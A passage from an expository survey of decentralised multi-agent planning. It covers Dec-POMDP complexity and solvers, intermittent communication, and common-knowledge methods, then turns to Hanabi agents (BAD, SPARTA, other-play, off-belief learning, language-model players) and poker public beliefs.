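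On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, the environment needs only 40 steps to pick the two cells, but each agent needs an answer for every one of more than a million cells. An agent's history is its cell, so its final prescription is a map from cells to tile types, which is a complete tiling. A coordinator who chooses that prescription has to solve the original puzzle. If both agents saw both cells, the puzzle would become trivial because they would need only two tiles that fit together.

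Finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, and NEXP provably contains problems that no algorithm can solve in polynomial time, so no exact method for Dec-POMDPs can run in polynomial time on every problem. This limit applies to methods based on the coordinator or the occupancy state, and to any future reformulation. The corresponding single-agent problem, the POMDP, is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst team problems to take doubly exponential time, compared with exponential time for a POMDP.

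Accepting a nearly optimal plan does not remove the worst case either, and if the task never ends, no algorithm can solve every problem. Restricting the problem can make it easier. *Dec-MDPs* are Dec-POMDPs in which the agents' observations together reveal the state. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that solving a Dec-MDP is NP-complete if no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they observe. An agent then needs to know only its current local state, so its strategy is short enough to write down quickly.

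### What solvers achieve

A particular problem can be much easier than the worst case. On the recycling-robots problem, in which two robots collect cans and recharge, the program FB-HSVI planned 100 steps in under three seconds. In this problem, each robot's latest observation makes its earlier ones irrelevant. On the tiger problem, FB-HSVI needed 66 seconds to plan ten steps. At least one of its results cannot be within 0.01 of the optimum, as all of them are supposed to be. For ten steps of Box Pushing, in which two robots move small boxes alone or a large one together, it reported a value of 223.74, but Sinha and colleagues list a later plan worth 224.28.

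Another family of exact solvers builds a plan forward from the first step, always extending the partial plan with the highest optimistic estimate of its value. The leading version fixes the action for one history at a time, so at the third step of the tiger problem it evaluates 24 small extensions instead of 6,561 large ones. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) reports results for this version on a current desktop processor. It took 6 seconds to solve nine steps of the tiger problem and 271 seconds to solve ten. On Box Pushing, it took 18 seconds for four steps and ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory at five.

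Longer tasks require approximation. In "Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*", Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) base each agent's actions on only its last few observations, and their search discards the least promising partial plans. To estimate how much this loses, they also compute an upper bound on the team's best possible performance by solving an easier problem, in which all the agents learn the hidden state every few steps. The extra information cannot hurt the team, and the planner can start afresh each time the state is revealed.

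Sinha and colleagues instead give each agent a fixed number of memory states. An agent with one memory state can react only to its latest observation. The table compares the rewards over 100 steps. Mars Rovers is a problem in which vehicles visit and sample sites.

| Problem | Hidden states | Koops and colleagues | Sinha and colleagues, one memory state | Sinha and colleagues, three or four memory states | Upper bound |
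|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 2 | 170.9 | −123.0 | 152.0 | 206.4 |
| Box Pushing | 100 | 2,433.5 | 2,228.6 | 2,421.3 | 2,453.4 |
| Mars Rovers | 256 | 234.1 | 252.6 | 253.9 | 265.7 |

The best Box Pushing plan is within 1% of the upper bound, and the runs that produced it took about seven minutes in total. The gap is 17% for the tiger problem, and nobody knows how much of that comes from the plan and how much from a loose bound. Box Pushing and Mars Rovers are larger but need almost no memory, while the tiger problem has only two hidden states and cannot be solved well without it. Sinha and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a test problem by how much its agents must remember as well as by its size. Good scores on Box Pushing or Mars Rovers are therefore weak evidence that a method can handle long private histories.

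Other solvers exploit special structure. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) covers robot tasks in which only the starting state is uncertain. Its solver adapts a method that improves agents' strategies until they are person-by-person optimal, so it may miss the team optimum. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) exploits symmetry. If the agents are interchangeable, the planner can track only how many of them use each strategy. For ten agents with 128 strategies each, this reduces about 1.2 × 10^21 combinations to about 4.6 × 10^14.

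### Sharing that comes and goes

Many teams can communicate only at some times and places. For example, aircraft and boats evacuating patients may lose contact when someone jams their signals. Al-Husseini and colleagues model this as *semi-decentralised* control. The time until each agent can next communicate is random, and its probability distribution may depend on the hidden state and the agents' actions. The agent acts on its own memory until that time has passed, then copies its history to a shared blackboard and reads what the other connected agents have posted.

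The agents can therefore choose actions that let them talk later. Suppose the rescuers can move to a place where their radios work, at a loss of 2. If they know there is a fire, they should move, because sharing their signals earns 6 − 2 = 4 and staying apart earns 0. If they know there is no fire, they should stay where they are, which earns 5.36.

Al-Husseini and colleagues extended the exact search to this model and compared it with no sharing and full sharing.

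| Problem | Steps | No sharing | Semi-decentralised | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Firefighting | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box Pushing | 5 | 107.73 | 109.09 | 109.09 |
| Mars Rovers, radio beacons at drill sites | 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Mars Rovers, radio beacons at survey sites | 6 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| Medical evacuation | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

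The benefit of sharing depends heavily on where the agents can talk. Beacons at the drill sites give the rovers almost the full benefit, while beacons at the survey sites give them none over six steps. Occasional sharing can also make planning faster, as in the tiger problem, where it cut planning time from 271 seconds to less than one. But planning for the rovers with beacons at the survey sites took 143 seconds instead of 4, because the planner had to handle both shared and separate histories and could merge few of them.

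The model includes no sharing, full sharing and sharing after a fixed delay as special cases, and, like the Dec-POMDP, it is NEXP-complete. Al-Husseini and colleagues also call it equivalent to full sharing, which is too strong. A team that shares everything can imitate one that does not, but the sharing team's best plan may yield a higher reward, as the table shows.

### What a subgroup has in common

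Two agents can use information they have in common even when a third agent lacks it. Suppose robots 1 and 2 can see each other and a crate, and robot 3 is around a corner. If their cameras are perfect and both robots know how far each can see, the crate's position is common knowledge between them. They can choose a joint action based on it without sending a message, as long as they follow the same rule and break ties the same way.

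In 2019, Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used this idea to build a learning method called multi-agent common knowledge reinforcement learning (MACKRL). A top-level controller uses the whole team's common knowledge to divide the agents into pairs. Each pair's controller then uses that pair's common knowledge either to choose a joint action or to let the two agents decide separately. Every agent runs its own copy of the controllers with the same random numbers, so the copies produce the same outputs.

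The method trades coordination against information. A larger group can coordinate more of the team's actions, but it has less common knowledge, since anything commonly known among all three robots is also commonly known in each pair. Agents that decide individually can use everything they have seen, but their actions may not fit together. Noisy cameras would weaken the method further, because robots 1 and 2 could see the crate in different places and their copies of the controller could then choose different joint actions.

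## Hanabi: hidden cards and public hints

In the card game Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except her own. They win or lose as a team. *The Hanabi Challenge* proposed the game as a test for AI in 2019, partly because players can communicate only through their moves in the game.

The team builds five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5, which makes 50 cards. With two players, each holds five. On her turn, a player does one of three things:

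- She plays a card. If it is the next card for its colour, it goes on the pile and the team scores a point. If not, the team loses one of its three lives.
- She discards a card, which earns the team a hint token.
- She spends one of the team's hint tokens, of which there are eight at the start, to name a colour or a rank and point out every card of that kind in her partner's hand.

A perfect score is 25. Under the strict rules, a team that loses all three lives scores 0, although some researchers let it keep its points.

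### What the players have in common

The common information consists of the played and discarded cards, the remaining lives and tokens, and every hint so far. In a two-player game, a player's private information is her partner's hand. With three players, two of them see each hand, but it is still private because its holder cannot see it. Nobody knows the order of the deck.

The sharing rule is fixed, as in the earlier cases, but the information that becomes common depends on the move. A hint adds some facts about the partner's cards to the common information, and a play or discard adds the identity of one card. The players therefore choose what to share, and each hint uses up a token.

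Only one player moves at a time, so the coordinator needs one prescription per turn, which is a function from the hand the player sees to a move. At the start of a two-player game, that hand can be any of about nine million sequences of cards. Even if the coordinator considered only two moves for each hand, the number of prescriptions would have about 2.7 million digits.

### How a hint tells more than its words

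In a simplified game, the deck has only four cards: red 1, red 2, blue 1 and blue 2. Ben holds an older card, red 2, and a newer card, blue 1. Anna can see both. Nobody has played yet, so only the 1s are playable. Anna says "red" and points to the older card.

Taken literally, the hint means that the older card is red and the newer one, which she did not point to, is blue. That leaves four of the twelve possible hands. Now suppose that Anna and Ben have agreed on one of two prescriptions:

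- *Newer-card rule:* if the newer card is a 1, name the colour of the older card. Otherwise, name the older card's rank.
- *Older-card rule:* if the older card is a 1, name its colour. Otherwise, name its rank.

| Ben's hand (older, newer) | Literal content only | Newer-card rule | Older-card rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| red 1, blue 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| red 1, blue 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| red 2, blue 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
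| red 2, blue 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Under the newer-card rule, Ben knows that his newer card is the blue 1, even though Anna pointed to his other card. He knows this because she would have named a rank if the newer card had been a 2. The radio senders signalled in the same way, but they used silence instead of a hint.

If Anna follows the newer-card rule and Ben thinks she is following the older-card rule, he plays the red 2 and the team loses a life.

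### The Bayesian Action Decoder

Foerster, Song and colleagues applied the coordinator approach to the full two-player game in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They call the coordinator a "public agent" and a prescription a "partial policy". Their program, BAD, handles each turn as follows.

1. The public agent takes the common information and the current common-information belief about both hands.
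2. A neural network turns these into a prescription. Given the common data and any one hand, it outputs a probability for each move. A random seed that both players know then selects one move for each hand, so both players have the same deterministic prescription.
3. The player whose turn it is feeds in the hand she actually sees and makes the resulting move.
4. Both players observe the move. They sample possible hands from the belief and check which of them would have led to that move under the prescription.
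5. They update the belief and pass it to the next turn.

The players query the network only for the real hand and the sampled hands (3,000 in training and 20,000 in the final tests), so they never write out the whole prescription.

The shared seed also solves a problem in training. A learning program has to try different moves, but if a player moves at random, her partner can't infer much from her move. With a shared seed, the players try out a whole prescription together, and each move remains informative because both know which move she would have made with any other hand.

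At the start, the two hands can form about $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ combinations, far too many for an exact belief. BAD instead stores separate probabilities for each of the ten cards in the players' hands. For card $i$, the probability that it is a card of type $f$, such as a red 3, is

$$B_i(f) \propto \Big(C(f) - \sum_{j \neq i} B_j(f)\Big)\, M_i(f)\, L_i(f).$$

$C(f)$ is the number of copies that nobody has yet played or discarded. The sum, which is subtracted from it, is the number of copies that the other nine positions probably hold. $M_i(f)$ is 1 if card $i$ could be an $f$ given the hints so far, and 0 otherwise. $L_i(f)$ represents what the players have inferred from one another's moves. After each move, BAD takes the sampled hands with an $f$ in position $i$ and multiplies $L_i(f)$ by the fraction of them for which the prescription gives that move. Because every $B_i$ depends on the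 others, BAD repeats the calculation up to 100 times.

### What BAD keeps and what it approximates

BAD keeps the central construction of the exact theory. The public agent uses only common information and chooses prescriptions, which are functions from hands to moves, instead of single moves. Its next belief depends on the whole prescription, including the moves it assigned to hands that nobody held.

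The belief, however, is approximate. Splitting the belief into one factor per agent lost nothing for the radio senders, because their buffers were independent given the common information, but cards from one deck are not independent, and a move can depend on several cards at once. Suppose Anna names the colour of Ben's older card when exactly one of his cards is a 1, and a rank otherwise. After "red", his hand is equally likely to be red 1 and blue 2 or red 2 and blue 1. A belief that stores a separate probability for each card records only that each has an even chance of being a 1. Multiplying these probabilities gives 1/4 to each of the four hands in the table, so half the probability goes to hands that Anna's hint has ruled out.

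BAD also improves its network gradually instead of searching over prescriptions. The network can represent a different best move for every hand, but training is not guaranteed to find the team optimum.

### Scores and conventions

Foerster and colleagues first tested an exact version of BAD on a game with two cards and three moves per player, where it beat ordinary policy-gradient learning, which adjusts a network towards moves that led to higher rewards. On Hanabi, they then compared BAD with two hand-written programs and two recurrent networks, which carry a learned memory from turn to turn. The recurrent networks received beliefs based only on hints and card counts. Each learned agent played 100,000 test games.

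| Program | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written) | 23.09 | 29.5% |
| FireFlower (hand-written) | 23.37 | 52.6% |
| Recurrent network, basic card counts | 23.62 | 36.5% |
| Recurrent network, corrected card counts | 23.92 | 47.5% |
| BAD | 24.17 | 58.6% |

Under the strict rules, BAD scores 23.92. Players who cheat by looking at their own cards average about 24.9, which leaves little room for improvement. The inferences from moves add only a quarter of a point over the best recurrent network, but they raise the share of perfect games by 11 percentage points.

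The program developed conventions its designers had not given it. When one player names red or yellow, the other plays her newest card next more than 80% of the time, whichever cards the hint pointed to. By the researchers' measure, the players get about 40% of their information about the cards from conventions like this one, and the rest from literal hints and counting.

David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, studied some of BAD's games. He admired its early play and its tracking of old inferences, but found mistakes near the end of games. In one nearly won game, an agent gave a hint that made the belief less accurate, and its partner then discarded a useful 4.

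In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent network with a standard policy-gradient method and no explicit belief about the cards, and it averaged 24.51 in two-player games. For two-player scores, this contradicts Foerster and colleagues' conclusion that calculating beliefs explicitly works better than leaving them to a recurrent network's memory.

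### Searching during the game

SPARTA, a search program from 2019, looks ahead, unlike BAD. It starts from a complete strategy for every player, called a *blueprint*. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), it computes the belief about the hidden cards exactly from the blueprint. For each legal move, it samples hands from that belief and plays out the rest of the game. It then picks the move with the highest average score. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that this takes four seconds when there are about 20 moves to compare.

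If only one player searches, her partner keeps to the blueprint, so this is a person-by-person improvement. A small game from *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) shows what such an improvement can miss. Each player gets one of two cards at random. Player 1 chooses A, B or C. Player 2 sees that choice but not player 1's card, then chooses a, b or c. After B, the team earns 8 if player 2 replies b and 4 otherwise, whatever the cards. After A or C, it earns 10 if player 2 gives the reply listed below and nothing otherwise.

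| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | Winning reply to A | Winning reply to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | i | a | a |
| I | ii | c | c |
| II | i | c | none |
| II | ii | a | a |

If the blueprint is B followed by b, the team earns 8. Player 1 sees that A or C followed by b would earn nothing, and player 2 sees that any other reply to B would earn 4, so neither player changes their action. But if player 1 plays C with card I and A with card II, player 2 can tell which card she holds, and the team always earns 10. A coordinator finds this plan by comparing player 1's nine prescriptions, each paired with player 2's best replies. The paper's own method also trains a network on common beliefs, but it prioritizes finding the team optimum over scaling and does not handle games as large as Hanabi.

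In Hanabi, SPARTA cannot feasibly plan even one move per player jointly, because the second player's reply can differ after each of the first player's 20 moves, which makes about $20^{20}$ joint plans. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* avoids listing these plans by retraining the blueprint's network for the current position during the game. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) reports 24.62 as the best two-player score with this method. With three, four and five players, a hand-written program improved by SPARTA reached 24.83, 24.96 and 24.94.

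### Language models at the table

General language models can play Hanabi without any training on it. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 of them, mostly from 2025, in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best averaged 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced human players. Each average for a given team size comes from only ten games, and teams kept their points when they ran out of lives.

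Part of the difficulty was keeping track of what everyone knew. In one setting, the game software listed the possible identities of every card after each hint. In another, the models had to work these out and carry their own notes from turn to turn. Without the software's list, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 points lower. Because the notes were private, two players could disagree about what a third one knew, which a common-information belief rules out.

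### When the players do not know each other's prescriptions

BAD's belief is correct only if everyone knows which prescription produced each move. The coordinator theorem and SPARTA's computation of beliefs from the blueprint rely on the same assumption. Players who train together meet it automatically. As Garrido-Merchán puts it, turning the team into one decision-maker preserves the best achievable value but loses information about which of several optimal plans each agent will follow.

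Researchers measure the consequences by comparing *self-play*, in which agents play with the partners they trained with, to *cross-play*, in which they play with agents from separate training runs. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, a successor to BAD. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one case, an agent named a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card in her hand, but the partner took this as an instruction to play her second. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) reported a smaller drop, from 23.97 to 6.26.

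The problem is worse in larger teams. These are the averages that Forkel and colleagues report for their standard recurrent agents.

| Players | Trained together | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

A high self-play score is therefore no evidence that an agent can play well with partners it did not train with. In four-player games, agents that are nearly perfect in self-play score almost nothing when they are mixed in one team.

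### Ruling out arbitrary choices

Other-play, which Hu and colleagues proposed as a remedy in 2020, makes agents avoid choices that a stranger could not predict. Suppose two people must each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they score 0.9 for one particular lever and 1 for any of the others. Nothing distinguishes the other nine, so two strangers who each pick one of those will match only one time in nine. They should both pull the 0.9 lever, which agents trained by self-play would never choose.

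In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable in the same way. The five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) notes, without changing the game. During training, other-play randomly recolours the game separately for each agent. An agent therefore can't rely on "red" having a special meaning, because its partner may see that colour as blue.

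The average cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32, and the self-play score hardly changed. When the agents also had to predict whether their own cards were playable, other-play raised the cross-play score from 17.65 to 22.07. Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game each with an other-play agent and a self-play agent, averaging 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, though its teams still lost all their lives in 45% of games.

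Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it does not remove conventions that those symmetries leave unchanged. Swapping red and blue changes neither of Anna's rules, so Ben cannot use recolouring to choose between them. One other-play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

Cross-play scores might also overstate how well a method works if all its agents come from the same code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested this for other-play in Yokai, another cooperative card game. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different ones. But the 11 implementations compared were variants of one program, and the study had excluded another 11 that played poorly even in self-play.

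Forkel and colleagues found that a much simpler change can work even better in Hanabi. They gave agents a stronger reward for keeping their moves random during training, then had them always choose the most probable move in play. Two-player cross-play scores reached 24.45. They also proved that, in a simplified setting, enough randomness leads every training run to the same strategies, which treat symmetric choices alike but may be poor. In Yokai, the runs agreed only once the randomness was so strong that the agents could hardly play.

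### Starting from the literal meaning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) begin *Off-Belief Learning* with what a hint means when the players have agreed on nothing beforehand. At level 1, an agent interprets all past moves as if a random player had made them, but it plans as if everyone will play well from now on. Its belief is a common-information belief computed with a fixed, fictitious prescription instead of the real ones. This belief may be wrong about why a partner made a move, but separately trained agents all compute the same one.

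At this level, Ben would learn only the literal content of "red", and Anna would know that. She should say "1" and point to the newer card, because every 1 is playable at the start.

Level-2 agents interpret past moves as if level-1 players had made them, and agents at each higher level do the same with the level below. The agents thus acquire conventions, but each level follows from the one before it. For games in which players take turns, Hu and colleagues prove that each level has exactly one solution once the strength of the agents' preference for better moves is fixed. They also tested the agents as partners for a bot that imitates human players.

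| Two-player agents | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human-imitating bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Literal hints alone thus yield almost 21 points, and the conventions built on them add about three. Off-belief learning nearly closes the gap for partners from separate runs of the same method. The results with human-like partners, in the last column, are less encouraging because these partners use conventions that the agents cannot derive from the rules of the game.

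People also find it difficult to play with strangers. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents and a group of human experts were paired with a range of unfamiliar people. The agents scored higher than the experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours. The experts did better than the agents when the partners were also experts.

### Agreeing on conventions in words

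Human players often agree on conventions before a game without practising together. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a written set of human players' conventions and had the models write programs that play Hanabi. They then combined such a program with self-play by training a recurrent network and penalising it for departing from the program's moves.

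They tested the results with two kinds of unfamiliar partner. One was a pair of bots trained on human games, from the benchmark that Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. The other was a hand-coded bot that follows the written conventions.

| Two-player agents | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With the convention bot |
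|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, high randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid using GPT-6 Astra's program, conventions given | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

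The agents in the first row coordinate almost perfectly with one another but score less than half as much with the human-like bots, so high cross-play within one method is weak evidence that agents will play well with other partners. The hybrid scores best with both kinds of partner, and it scores higher with the convention bot than that bot does with a copy of itself (21.05).

The assumption that players know each other's prescriptions still applies with the written conventions, which nearly satisfy it by giving both players the same description of what a hint should mean. Even the program written without the conventions probably benefited from some knowledge of them, since the models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recall when Chirra and colleagues quizzed them on the conventions. All the partners in these tests were bots, so the scores do not show how the hybrid would do with people.

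### Public beliefs in poker

Poker players also hold private cards and make public moves, but their goals are opposed. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) presents ReBeL, a program that learns the value of a *public belief state*, the probabilities of the players' private cards given all public information, and searches from there. The paper traces the idea to research on decentralised POMDPs, and the poker program DeepStack had already used it. The beliefs are easier to handle than in Hanabi because a player in Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible starting hands, and DeepStack could update the probabilities exactly. Unlike a Hanabi player, a poker player has to randomise, because an opponent who could infer her cards from her bets would use them against her. Not knowing the other player's prescription also matters less in poker. In a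 two-player game with opposed goals, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does, whereas a Hanabi convention can fail completely with a partner who does not share it.
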